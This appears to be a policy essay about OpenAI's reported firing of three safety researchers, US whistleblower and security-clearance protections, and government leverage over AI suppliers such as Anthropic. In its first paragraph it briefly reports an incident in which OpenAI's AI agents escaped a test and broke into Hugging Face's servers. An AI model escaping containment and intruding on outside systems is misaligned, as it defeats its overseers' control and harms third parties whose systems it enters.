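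Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI models can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

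OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still send it something he shouldn't, and a company can use a minor breach as an excuse to fire a critic. Outsiders can't tell which happened here without knowing what the researchers shared.

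The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. That could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid it. Their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. That makes an outside audit less useful, since auditors often depend on staff to point out which records matter.

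OpenAI could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing with each evaluator on what staff can share, and letting the evaluator ask for more through someone outside the team it is examining. The company could also show the evidence against the three to an independent reviewer, who would publish a conclusion without the confidential details.

### Which whistleblowers the law protects

Private employers in the United States can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI had recently admitted that its exit agreements let it cancel the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. It dropped the terms and said it had never used them.

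California has since filled part of the gap. SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, bars developers from punishing employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers only employees whose job is to deal with critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't cover an employee who goes to METR or a newspaper. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Federal trade secrets law similarly protects an employee who confidentially tells an official or a lawyer about a suspected crime, but not one who tells an evaluator.

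Federal law protects contractors' staff who report serious wrongdoing connected with a government contract to Congress, an inspector general or certain others, and they can eventually take the employer to court. These protections don't cover work for intelligence agencies, including the NSA. A separate law forbids retaliation against contractors' staff at those agencies, but leaves enforcement to the president. Congress has also forbidden agencies to take away a clearance as punishment for a protected report. Employees who lose a clearance this way can appeal within the government, but that law doesn't let them sue.

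Suppose an engineer with a clearance learns from a classified document that an agency is using her company's model to spy on Americans illegally. She can tell the agency's inspector general or, if she follows the required steps, the congressional intelligence committees. She can't tell her uncleared manager, an outside evaluator or an ordinary lawyer what the document contains, and she could go to prison if she told a reporter. She would still have to submit her writing for prepublication review after moving to another job. An uncleared colleague who noticed the same thing in the company's own records could talk to many more people but would have fewer formal protections.

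The independence of the official channels also depends on the people who run them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's.

### Whether the government must be able to withdraw trust

A government must be able to stop sharing secrets with people it no longer trusts, often before it can prove anything against them. Jack Teixeira might have leaked less if his superiors had cut off his access when they first caught him misusing it. A rule that let people keep their clearances until a court had heard the case would protect some spies as well as some innocent employees.

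The government needs similar freedom with suppliers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the Pentagon and decline its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses. A commander needs to know before an operation that the software will work. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but it doesn't justify making an unrelated agency or a defence contractor's accounting department stop using Claude.

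Defenders of this power also say that contracts and courts limit it. Lin suspended the ban on Anthropic less than a month after the president announced it, which is fast for a court. But she had unusually clear evidence, because the president and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology on social media. A more careful official could let a contract expire, leave a company off the list of trusted partners, or suspend a few clearances, and give no reason beyond national security. Even without the grounds NSPM-11 added, agencies can usually end contracts for their own convenience. A company that loses a contract this way may recover some of its costs but seldom gets the contract back.

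Courts therefore protect better against open punishment than against quiet pressure, and they protect Anthropic better than they protect one of its engineers, who may not be able to afford years of litigation. Companies can help by making sure that no investigator or tester needs a clearance to keep her job. If the government then withdrew an employee's access, she would know less about some cases but could keep working and publishing.
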